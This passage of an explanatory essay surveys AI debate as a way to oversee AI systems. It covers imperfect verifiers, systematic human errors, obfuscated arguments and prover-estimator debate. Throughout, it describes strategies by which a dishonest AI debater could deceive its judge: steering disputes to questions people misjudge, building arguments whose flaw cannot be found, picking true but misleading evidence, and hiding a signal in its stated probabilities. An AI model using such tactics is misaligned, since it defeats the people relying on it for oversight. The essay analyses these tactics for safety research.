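Research on training with automatic verifiers, such as programs that check the answer to a maths problem, shows the same contrast. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews this work. If a verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, they multiply the training signal by

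J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

If a verifier accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 20 per cent of correct ones, a correct answer earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. The difference, J, is 0.7, which is less than the 1 a perfect verifier would give but still favours the correct answer. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) explains that J is zero for a verifier that guesses, and that below zero the signal favours wrong answers.

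*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested these two error rates by adding random errors to the rewards. Adjusting for the known rates brought the average score on six mathematics benchmarks close to that of training with correct rewards.

Such an adjustment cannot fix a verifier that always misjudges answers with a certain property. In experiments with errors of this kind, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that training could slow down, level off or collapse, depending on the type of error. The overall error rate alone was not enough to distinguish between these outcomes.

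The argument from mislabelled data still has some force, because a systematic error does harm only if the system comes across it during training. *Checking the Checkers* calls a wrongful acceptance exploitable when the system can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it. If the judge overrates one answer in a billion, and the system samples ten million answers without changing how it writes them, there is about a 1 per cent chance that it will produce an overrated answer. Developers can also penalise a system for moving far from its starting point, but in the experiments by Gao and colleagues this penalty worked no better than stopping the training early.

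A systematic error therefore matters more when the system can easily find answers that trigger it. A low error rate on ordinary answers is weak evidence that such answers are hard to find. In debate, the systems also influence which questions reach the judge.

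## Can debate still work when the judge is sometimes wrong?

Random errors are the easier part of the problem. The prime-counting debate over the first million or so numbers needs 20 halvings, so a person checks 20 sums and then tests one number. If each of the 21 checks has an independent 1 per cent chance of error, up to 19 per cent of debates could end with the wrong winner (1 − 0.99²¹). If three people do each check and the majority decides, that figure drops to about 0.6 per cent. Alice also cannot plan to exploit random errors, because nobody can predict where they will occur.

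A debate that needs fewer judgements gives people fewer chances to make mistakes. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits (zeros or ones) that a verifier must read to decide a debate. Alice again writes out a whole computation, and Bob names one step as wrong. The verifier reads the step's number, Alice's result for it, and the two results it depends on. For a computation of s steps, the verifier reads log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million steps.

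They prove that any problem a debate of reasonable length can settle needs only a number of reads proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. They estimate around 20 reads for an input of a million bits. At least that many are needed when the answer can depend on every bit, and the number may be a few times higher. For example, if the judge's own procedure took n² steps, the formula would give 43.

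The theorem assumes all-powerful debaters and a verifier who never misreads. It also leaves out human judgement, since each read only looks up a 0 or a 1, and the paper lists the overhead of adding questions for people as an open problem. If a person did the 23 reads and had a 1 per cent chance of error on each, up to 21 per cent of debates could go wrong. Asking again would fix that too, but it would not help with the judge who always thinks 91 is prime. A shorter debate would not stop Alice from steering towards that mistake either.

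### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Geoffrey Irving, one of the three researchers who proposed debate, has suggested a way to cope with systematic errors when nobody knows where they are. He starts from an ideal procedure, M, which is too long to run in full. M is usually a tree of questions, with the human oracle H answering those at the bottom. It also specifies whether the debaters can raise counterarguments, when to consult a person, and how to train the judges. M(H) is the result of running M with H's answers. A debate is a faster way to reach M(H), so it can only be as safe as M(H).

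M therefore has to deal with H's errors. It can average out random errors by repeating a question enough times. To avoid a systematic error, it has to ask a different question, such as whether 7 divides 91. Irving thinks this is a lot to demand. Developers are more likely to have a procedure that would be safe if H made no errors, or perhaps only random ones, but is unsafe with the real H.

His repair rests on one assumption about people. If questions x come from a distribution μ, then H is wrong on at most a share ε of them:

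Pr(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

Nobody has to know which questions these are. Where developers do know that people go wrong, they can deal with those questions separately.

In the new version of the game, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob also chooses a classifier, R, that marks some questions as untrustworthy. Whenever H answers a marked question, Bob can replace the answer with anything he likes. The only limit is that R may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.

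Suppose Alice's statement is false and would win only because of H's mistakes. An honest Bob can mark exactly the questions that H gets wrong, which are few enough by assumption, and correct the answers. The debate then runs as it would before a judge who makes no mistakes. But a dishonest Bob can use the same power to overwrite correct answers, so a true statement doesn't automatically win. Irving shows that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on an ε share of questions, wherever Bob puts them.

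Suppose the judge thinks 91 is prime. Let μ be the uniform distribution over the whole numbers from 1 to 128, and let the question be whether the number drawn is prime. If ε is 1 per cent, Bob can change the judge's answer for one number. The judge's answers give 32 primes, one too many. If Alice claims that there are at least 32, Bob wins by changing the answer for 91 to composite. If she claims at least 25, she wins, because Bob would have to change eight answers. She can't win by claiming an exact count, because Bob can always make the total differ from her number.

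The rule protects against false claims by rejecting some true ones. When Alice loses, her statement may still be true, and she may have lacked an argument that can tolerate errors. A proof in which every step matters usually fails because Bob only has to mark one step, while a claim with many separate supports can survive the loss of a few.

Irving is less sure what happens when debaters have limited computing power, as real ones do. If Bob can only use small classifiers, he can only correct errors that have a short description. For example, he could mark every question about a certain statistical test, but perhaps not a thousand unrelated mistakes. Irving suspects that some useful guarantee still holds, but he is not confident.

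### Ordinary questions and debate questions

The assumption means little until somebody specifies the distribution μ. It could be the natural distribution, meaning the questions people normally receive, or the induced distribution, meaning the questions trained debaters end up putting to the judge, and the two may have almost nothing in common.

Suppose human judges normally face a million different questions, all equally often, and get 10,000 of them wrong, an error rate of 1 per cent. Debaters trained against these judges may learn to bring every dispute to one of those 10,000 questions. The judges would then be wrong about every question they decide in a debate, even though they would still be right about 99 per cent of ordinary questions.

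Letting Bob overrule the judge doesn't help in this case. If μ is the natural distribution and ε is 1 per cent, he can mark all 10,000 questions and replace every answer the judge gives, so true statements would lose as well as false ones.

Developers could use the induced distribution instead. They may not know the natural distribution, but they can observe the induced one by recording what the trained debaters ask. However, people in this example are wrong about every induced question, so the assumption fails for any useful ε. The induced distribution also changes as the debaters are trained further, so an error rate measured earlier may no longer apply.

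If there were a limit on how far debaters could shift the distribution of questions, the judge's error rate in ordinary use would limit the error rate in debates. If no question is more than k times as common in debates as in ordinary use, an error share of ε can grow to at most kε. In the example, each question the judge gets wrong becomes 100 times as common, so the error share rises from 1 per cent to 100 per cent. If k were 5, the share could not exceed 5 per cent. But nobody has shown how to keep k small, and a debater who gains by finding the judge's mistakes has a reason to make it large.

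### A snapshot of Bob

Even with a known μ, the rule as stated is impossible to follow, because R has to specify a verdict for every question that could come up. If questions are 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ of them, and Bob cannot write out that many verdicts at the start of a debate.

Irving gets around this by using a copy of Bob as the classifier. After Bob has seen the question under debate, the developers save his state and call the saved copy Cliff. To find out whether a question is marked, they ask Cliff whether he would reject it. They reset Cliff to the saved state each time, so he cannot change his policy in response to earlier questions. Alice and Bob both continue after the snapshot, so each can be said to know what Cliff would do.

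The developers also check that Cliff keeps to his limit by asking him about questions drawn from μ. In a sample of 1,000, he will reject about ten if his rejection rate is 1 per cent, and about fifty if it is 5 per cent. In the debate that follows, Bob can set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

This check is weak if debate questions differ from those in the sample. Cliff could accept nearly everything in the sample but reject everything that resembles a debate question. This is the same gap between natural and induced questions.

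The main difficulty, which Irving leaves unsolved, is that Cliff has to work out his whole policy before the debate begins. He needs some idea of where people go wrong in every part of a huge tree of questions, though the debate will follow only one path through it. It might be possible to build Cliff step by step as the debate moves down the tree. But different branches can lead to the same question, so Bob cannot simply divide his allowance among the branches and decide how to use each share when he reaches that branch.

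### Can anyone measure ε?

Wei Dai raised two objections to this proposal. One concerned Irving's wish for assumptions about people that experiments can verify. Dai asked how an experiment could verify ε when many of the questions that matter have no true answers to compare with people's answers.

Irving replied that more resources sometimes produce more accurate answers. Developers who know μ could draw a sample of questions from it, give them to a team with more expertise and more time, and see how often the team overturns the ordinary verdict. If the team correctly overturns 3 per cent of the verdicts, ε must be at least 3 per cent. However, the comparison misses any mistake the team shares with the ordinary judges, and these may be most of the mistakes on questions nobody can answer well.

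Irving also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress and then lowering it a little. He admitted this "isn't amazing". Developers would learn how much protection they can have without stalling the project, but the assumption could still be false at that value of ε. Dai's objection therefore still holds for errors that better-resourced people would also make, but Irving's replies weaken it for other errors.

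Dai's other objection concerned which questions have an argument that survives errors on an ε share of μ. In his analogy, a halting oracle replaces the person. The oracle determines whether any given program will eventually stop, which no ordinary algorithm can do for every program. Alice and Bob debate whether a particular program stops, and μ picks programs uniformly at random. The answers that bear on that program are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob can overwrite all of them. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

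Dai noted that this assumes Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the question, and was unsure how relevant the analogy is. The snapshot version does let Bob see the question first. How much this helps him depends on μ. If μ covers everything people ever judge, all the questions about one city's transit plan may make up 0.01 per cent of it, so a Bob with an allowance of 1 per cent can reject them all. If μ covers only questions about transit plans, Bob can reject very few of them, but people may be wrong about far more than 1 per cent of such a specialised set. Irving's result is correct either way, but Dai's analogy suggests that Alice could prove almost nothing if μ is broad.

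### Arguments that can absorb mistakes

Two protocols from 2026 need few human judgements because they restrict debate to arguments that a few wrong answers cannot overturn. In one of them, the single-system protocol in *How to Avoid Debate*, a system can lie about the output only by misreporting more than a share ε of the human answers, where ε is the share that can be wrong without changing the output. Random checks will probably find one of the misreported answers. If ε is 1 per cent, a system that lies has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 checks.

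The full protocols must also ensure that the system asked the right questions. The number of human judgements they need is roughly proportional to 1/ε. If later questions depend on earlier answers, and the guarantee has to hold against a system with unlimited computing power, that number also grows with the number of layers of questions. Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable with a single system. The paper cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol can cover every computation, because when the output depends on every answer, the verifier has to check every answer.

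The same tolerance helps with human error, because the output is still correct if people misjudge fewer than 1 per cent of the questions used in the computation. Here the computation determines the questions, so no debater can steer towards the ones that people misjudge. But if the task is to check a contract that the system wrote, the system could have filled it with clauses that people tend to misjudge.

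The paper argues that human judgement is error-prone, so an output that changes when a few answers change isn't very meaningful. It suggests making tasks more robust by taking the majority answer from several people or by rephrasing questions, which might avoid some systematic errors.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, keep both debaters and have Bob test how fragile Alice's argument is. In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob doesn't have to know which ones, because a paper he picks at random from the 66 has about a one-in-four chance of being among them. If Alice had said that 50 papers support the claim, a single bad one would be enough to overturn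 it, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the protocol, Alice loses if her argument is this fragile.

To measure fragility, Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of subclaims whose reversal would flip the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The argument's sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition. For 66 papers out of 99, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is about 4. For 50 out of 99, ρ is 50. Alice loses if ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues on it.

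After d rounds, a person judges the remaining subclaim. Li and colleagues prove that if Alice's original answer was wrong, she loses with probability at least ρ^−d, whatever she does. If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, this lower bound is 1 in 64, so about 290 repetitions would catch her 99 per cent of the time. A full check of three levels with 99 subclaims each would take almost a million judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask people questions.

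This theorem treats people's answers at the bottom as correct by definition. Suppose all 66 papers are good, but people wrongly reject three. Sixteen repetitions would catch a liar whose list included 17 bad papers 99 per cent of the time. But an honest Alice who lists all 66 would lose at least one of those sixteen more than half the time, because Bob would pick a paper that people misjudge. She can avoid this by predicting the judges' mistakes and claiming only 63, which is still a comfortable majority.

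So an argument with low sensitivity can tolerate scattered human errors as well as expose lies. It is less useful against errors that share a cause. If 20 of the 66 papers rely on a statistical method that people wrongly distrust, Alice is left with 46, which is too few to establish her claim even though it is true.

### When the person slips while checking

The protocols so far say nothing about how often a person carries out a check wrongly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, put that into the theorem. In their model, one AI system defends a claim and a person checks pieces of it. Let q be the largest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person does correctly, and c the smallest chance that the person does it correctly. At worst, a false claim passes every check that the person does wrongly, so its chance of passing is at most

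q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after every pass. They reject the claim at the first failure and accept it once the score reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the person will accept a false claim with probability at most δ, however the system adapts its answers. If a true claim needs K checks, the person accepts it with probability at least (ac)ᴷ, where a is the smallest chance that the system answers a check adequately. (The theorem also allows a and c to change from one check to the next.)

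When the judge is sometimes wrong, more checks protect against false claims but give a true claim more chances to fail. In one example, a system claims that C is the product of two 20-by-20 matrices (tables of numbers), A and B. A person can check this by choosing a random list t of zeros and ones, working out A(Bt) and Ct, and comparing them, which is much less work than repeating the multiplication. A wrong product passes each check at most half the time. The targets are to accept a false claim at most 5 per cent of the time and a true one at least 90 per cent of the time.

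| How the person checks | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Four random checks would accept too many false claims, and six would reject too many true ones. The full multiplication is exact but misses the 5 per cent target, because the model assumes that a person is more likely to make a mistake on a long task. The comparison depends on that assumption, since the full multiplication meets both targets if Zhang and colleagues halve the mental load they assign to it.

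For other tasks, no number of checks is suitable. A ten-session conference timetable has 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. If only one requirement fails, a random check has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. With c at 0.9, a person would need 332 passes in a row to reach the 5 per cent target, and the chance of making no mistake in 332 checks is less than one in a million billion.

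The theorem requires c to hold at every point in the conversation and against any system, including one that gives accurate records in a confusing layout. Zhang and colleagues stress that an average success rate is not evidence for this. Suppose an organiser handles 99 of the 100 timetable requirements correctly but always misreads times given in another time zone, and the only clash involves such a time. They are 99 per cent accurate on average, but c is zero for the one check that matters. The theorem covers people who make random errors, but it covers systematic errors only if someone can rule out checks like that one.

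Nobody has measured c for people. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, but the questioner didn't follow the protocol's checks or its rule for accepting. On 198 difficult science questions, a smaller model accepted 6 per cent of a larger model's deliberately wrong answers, and 9 per cent when the larger model had also been told that it was facing a weaker one. On a harder exam, with the same two models and no instruction to deceive, the questioner accepted 32 per cent of wrong first answers and only 25 per cent of right ones.

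### True evidence that steers the judge

A judge can also reach the right verdict but be misled about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes an imagined debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so wins. But from the evidence of damage, this debater picks the items that suggest neglected maintenance, which nobody had asked about. Every statement is true and the verdict is correct, yet the judge may now blame the maintenance crew, and that belief could influence later judgements.

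Holland and colleagues prove a theorem about the version of debate in which Alice states, at each step, the probability that a person would answer yes. Bob objects only if her figure is clearly off, so she can shift every figure up or down by a small amount Δ to signal a hidden hypothesis. Her chance of winning hardly changes as long as Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is about 150 times K, a constant measuring how sensitive the task is to shifts in these probabilities. The information in the transcript about the hidden hypothesis grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until the transcript reveals a fixed share of the hypothesis.

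The signal is very faint. Even with K = 1, Alice has to keep Δ below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. The theorem measures what an observer could in principle extract from the transcript, and doesn't show that a person would notice the signal or change their mind. The people in this model answer each question independently, with fixed probabilities that framing cannot alter. The theorem is therefore better evidence of a gap in debate's guarantees than of any effect on real judges.

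Holland and colleagues propose that Bob should also be able to object to a consistent bias in Alice's figures over the last W steps. If Alice skewed her figures by 1/(d√W) or more, she would then win less than 1 per cent of the time, while an honest Alice would still win at least 60 per cent of the time. Comparing the two thresholds shows that W has to exceed 256 before the new rule catches anything that the original rule lets through. The verifier also has to estimate the correct probability for every step in the window, which uses up some of the human judgements that the protocol was meant to save. The test only detects figures that are slightly wrong, so the debater in the bridge example would pass it, because each piece of evidence is accurate and the bias lies in what the debater chooses to mention.

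## What if neither debater can find the faulty step?

For debate to work, the judge has to get the small questions right, and a debater has to bring the judge the small question that exposes the mistake. In the prime-counting game, Bob could do this because he knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. If he had known only that she was wrong somewhere, the judge might never have seen the mistake. Researchers use the term "obfuscated argument" for an argument that has a wrong conclusion and a faulty step that neither debater can find.

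### Debates about physics

The problem turned up in experiments described in *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020). People played both the debaters and the judge, and argued about physics problems involving icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement ensured that the debate questions were too hard for the judges to answer alone.

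Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them.

| What a dishonest debater could do | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Avoid precise answers and steer away from weak points | Both sides state explicit claims and objections, and the debate continues on one of them |
| Make true claims that are misleading together | The debaters can argue about which answer the claims support |
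| Use an ambiguous word and choose its meaning later | The opponent can question a copy of the debater, saved when the debater made the statement |
| Return to the same question for ever | A debater pays part of their score to choose where the debate goes next |
| Overstate a probability | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

The last change was necessary because a debater who claims to be 99.99 per cent sure, when 98 per cent would be right, looks like the better forecaster 98 per cent of the time. Saving a copy of an AI system is easy, but a person can't be copied, so one substitute was to put the question to a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement.

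None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they studied, and they knew no way to tell it from an honest one. Each wrong argument branched into many subclaims, and at the early splits nobody could tell which branch contained the mistake. Honest arguments were long too. In their examples, a tree could have around 30 claims with less than half of it written out.

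The judges also had to be very precise. At the bottom of these trees, the largest disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100 per cent or 96 per cent likely to be true. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

The evidence is a set of example arguments rather than a measured success rate, and nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Irving and others had raised the theoretical problem years earlier, according to Barnes and Christiano, who added the observation that people can often create this situation when arguing about ordinary physics in ordinary language.

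### One flaw in a thousand steps

Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is wrong. Bob has good reasons to think her conclusion is false, but he doesn't know where the flaw is. If a judge checks ten steps at random, the chance of finding it is 1 per cent. Splitting the argument in half ten times narrows it to a single step, but Bob has to guess which half to pursue each time, so he reaches the flaw in only about one debate in 1,000.

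| Faulty steps out of 1,000 | Chance that 10 random checks find one | Chance that 100 random checks find one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 65% | More than 99.99% |

Random checks therefore work well for an argument whose conclusion can be wrong only if many of its steps are wrong, or for one short enough to check nearly all of it. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

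If the judge rejects any long argument that Bob says contains a hidden flaw, a dishonest Bob can defeat a correct argument by making the same claim. Whether the argument is correct or flawed, Alice says a flaw is unlikely, Bob says there is probably one somewhere, and the steps the judge checks look fine. If the judge checked every step, all 1,000 would pass in the correct argument and 999 would pass in the flawed one.

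An honest expert may still find the wrong argument suspicious. Someone who has solved many physics problems, for example, might sense that the approach is needlessly messy. The suspicion doesn't help unless the expert can explain it to the judge, and an intuition learned from hundreds of examples may not break down into steps that a layperson can check.

### A number that is hard to factor

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. A fast test can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors, but no known fast method finds the factors of a number this large.

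Bob correctly says that RSA-2048 is not prime. He runs a test and offers a proof that the test is reliable, which says that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test correctly identifies numbers with factors. Alice says the number is prime. She picks a value X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't reliably tell which. If he could, he could find a factor by repeating the process. The factors have 1,024 bits each, so he would have to guess correctly about 1,000 times in a row to find one.

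Alice can give the same reply to Bob's proof, saying that one of his two steps must be wrong although she doesn't know which. If they keep splitting both arguments, each debate ends at a small claim that one side says is certainly true and the other says is very probably true. All of Bob's claims will be true and nearly all of Alice's will be, so the judge cannot tell the arguments apart without checking a huge number of steps.

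Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. Bob could explain that checking his proof is much easier than factoring the number. Alice should be able to find a mistake in his proof if there is one, so her failure to do so is evidence that the proof is sound, while Bob's failure to find a factor is not evidence that none exists. A judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on a search nobody can carry out. Barnes and Christiano expect practical cases to be harder to recognise, and point out that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

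### What limited debaters can verify

The 2018 theorem reaches PSPACE because its debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had extended the result to NEXP by using the saved copies for questioning. NEXP includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. Nobody expected real systems to have unlimited power, but researchers hoped that a system could use its own concepts to find its way through an enormous argument and show the judge the few parts that mattered.

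They now consider this hope too optimistic. If the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with its own resources. For debaters that run in polynomial time, these are the problems in the class MA, named after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, gives Arthur a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time. MA is like NP, except that Arthur may use random numbers and has a small chance of error.

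The proof may have taken enormous effort to find, such as a long training run, but it has to be short enough to write out. If it is, the debaters can write down their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human judge can check every step. The 2023 transcript protocol also requires Alice to write everything out, so it needs fewer human judgements but doesn't work for longer arguments.

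This is a large loss if AI systems know things the way human experts do. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident in far more answers than they could support with an argument a layperson could verify step by step. Experts use concepts that shorten their reasoning, and the evidence for those concepts may be long experience rather than a chain of logic.

Amplification has the same weakness, even without a dishonest debater. It can fail whenever the person chooses subquestions that the system cannot answer. For example, to find out whether RSA-2048 is prime, someone might divide the possible factors into thousands of ranges and ask whether each range contains one. "No" is the right answer for nearly every range, so a system that always says no will look very accurate, and the combined answer will be that the number is prime. The discussion under *Debate update*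 makes the general point that a tree of bad subquestions with a wrong answer can look just like a tree of good ones with a right answer. Telling them apart may require unpacking the whole tree.

### Short for the machine, long for the person

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes this problem with two oracles. The human oracle H answers the questions people can judge. A second oracle, which we can call D, represents what the AI systems have learned to answer. D answers everything H does and more, and either oracle can reply "I don't know". A person can settle any question D answers, but only by working through many smaller steps.

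Suppose the AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step would take 1,000 smaller steps to write in a form that people can judge. The full human version would have a million steps. In a debate with two levels, Alice writes out the system's 1,000 steps and Bob disputes one. She expands that step into 1,000 smaller ones, Bob disputes one of those, and a person checks it. Alice has written 2,000 steps instead of a million, and more levels would reduce the number further.

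The saving depends on Bob knowing which step to dispute. Alice can include questions to which D replies "I don't know" and make up answers, only one of which is wrong. Bob has the same oracle, so he cannot tell which one. To be sure of finding it, he would have to expand all 1,000 steps, and the debate would again need a million.

One possible defence is for Bob to show that Alice is bluffing. In the RSA case, he could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy claims to know and gets it wrong, Bob has shown that Alice's claims about such ranges are unreliable.

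This works only if Bob can create questions with planted answers and Alice cannot distinguish them from real ones. Bob can't do this for some puzzles, such as finding an input that a cryptographic scrambling function turns into a required kind of output, because even producing a single puzzle together with its solution is hard. A reader asked why the copy of Alice couldn't just say that it didn't know. The reply was that this would count against her only if Bob's question was as hard as the original, and nobody knew how to define that similarity in difficulty in a useful way.

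### Asking for probabilities

A programmer reviewing badly organised code may be confident that it contains bugs without being able to point to one. A sensible response is to approve the code only if its author supplies convincing tests. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) builds a debate around a similar idea. Instead of finding the flaw, Bob only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be sound, and Alice has to show that he is wrong.

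Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states a probability that the true answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
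4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and the protocol works out whether the current claim would be true in that case.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. The person gets the necessary details of the proof from a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate, so Alice cannot adjust them to suit the dispute.

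Alice's reward in each round is

rᵏ × a × (m − p)

and Bob's is the negative of that. Here p is Bob's earlier probability for the current claim, and m is 1 if the claim comes out true in the random draw and 0 if it doesn't. In the last round, m is the person's verdict. The number a is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Rounds count down from d to 0, and r is less than 1, so the last round matters most. Alice also receives rᵈ⁺¹ at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate.

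The rewards penalise Bob for giving inconsistent probabilities. Suppose he says that a claim is 30 per cent likely, then gives probabilities for the subclaims that imply it is 80 per cent likely. Alice gains 0.5 on average, multiplied by the weight for that round, if she has said that 30 per cent is too low, and loses the same amount if she has said it is too high.

Suppose Alice defends an obfuscated argument, a ten-step proof in which one step is wrong and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the proof is certainly wrong, that exactly one step is faulty, and that each step is equally likely to be faulty. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison between them. She then has to pick a step, which Bob has called 90 per cent likely to be sound. If she says this estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average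 of zero. Saying it is too high also averages zero.

Suppose instead that the proof is correct and Bob makes the same claim. Any step Alice picks will be sound, so she gains 0.1 every time. Whether this deters Bob from lying depends on r. If r is 1/10, he would have lost only r², or 0.01, by being honest, so he loses more by lying. If r is 1/2, he would have lost 0.25 by being honest, so lying is the better choice. So r has to suit how fragile the argument is.

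### Stable and unstable arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues set r to 1/ρ, where ρ measures how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. Replace the true answers to the subclaims with uncertain ones, each with a chance of at most ε of being wrong. The split is ρ-stable if

Pr(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε

for every ε and every way in which the errors could coincide. This ρ is the same quantity as the sensitivity in the protocol by Li, Xun and colleagues.

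Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example of a stable argument in which two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, and the claim is that most do. Here ρ is 4, for the same reason as in the example of 66 papers out of 99. If each study has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated.

In the ten-step proof, ρ is 10 because every step is necessary. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of error and no two errors ever occur together, the proof fails half the time. For a proof with 1,000 necessary steps, ρ is 1,000, and under the same condition the proof is certain to be wrong even though each step is 99.9 per cent likely to be sound.

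Splitting a fragile proof more gradually doesn't make it robust. If Alice divides a proof of 1,024 steps into halves, then quarters and so on, ρ is only 2 for each split. But the guarantee depends on ρᵈ⁺¹, which is 2¹¹ = 2,048 after ten splits, so this is no better than checking every step.

### What the theorem promises

The theorem has one part for honest provers and one for dishonest provers. For the honest case, it assumes that Alice can correctly answer every question in her own argument, and that each split is ρ-stable. She can then earn an average of at least

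1/ρᵈ⁺¹

whatever Bob does. If each assumption fails on at most a share γ of questions, the guarantee covers at least 1 − 2γ of them.

For the dishonest case, the theorem says that every Alice has some opponent who can hold her average payoff to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η can be as small as the designers like if Bob does more work. This part needs no assumption about stability. Bob can win on average against a false argument even if it is fragile and nobody can find the flaw. The price is that true arguments may lose too when Alice has only fragile ones. A judge using this protocol would be safe from obfuscated arguments but might learn nothing about a long mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write such proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check them, and debate only the less formal claims.

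For stable arguments, the new protocol could require far fewer debates. Suppose each claim has ten subclaims, the argument has three levels (d = 3), and ρ is 4. Someone who follows a random path will find a single flaw about once in 1,000 debates. With the new protocol, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρᵈ, which is 64 here.

In the theorem, Bob's effort is comparable to Alice's only up to a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims this factor is about a billion. The proof treats q as a small constant, so the result concerns how the work grows with the length of the question. The proof also constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice can tell them from the truth. Developers could not do this, because the corrections require the true answers. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but training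 would have to find him by other means.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that Alice will answer more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly if training reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which she commits to a strategy knowing that Bob will respond as well as he can. For a bound of 95 per cent, ε would be 1 per cent. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the assumptions about Alice's knowledge and stability could then each fail on at most about 0.004 per cent of questions, and training would have to come within about 0.00004 of the best possible payoff.

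The original theorem, from June 2025, contained an error because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the definition given above.

### Does this solve the 2020 problem?

Beth Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a plainer account of the protocol's original version. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The 2020 post had asked how to distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. A judge could avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then reject true ones too. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in that post.

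Barnes described two reasons to hope that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice. They may be hard to construct, or honest debaters may usually have a short, stable argument available. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. But she also mentioned a counterexample from Christiano, in which a system learns to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without having any compact argument for why its translations are right.

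She also hopes for a protocol that can detect when debaters would have noticed a flaw. In the RSA example, both debaters understand the mathematics behind the primality test well enough to spot a false lemma, but neither can spot a false claim about where the factors are. Such a protocol could accept long, fragile arguments when the debaters would have noticed a flaw, and reject the rest.

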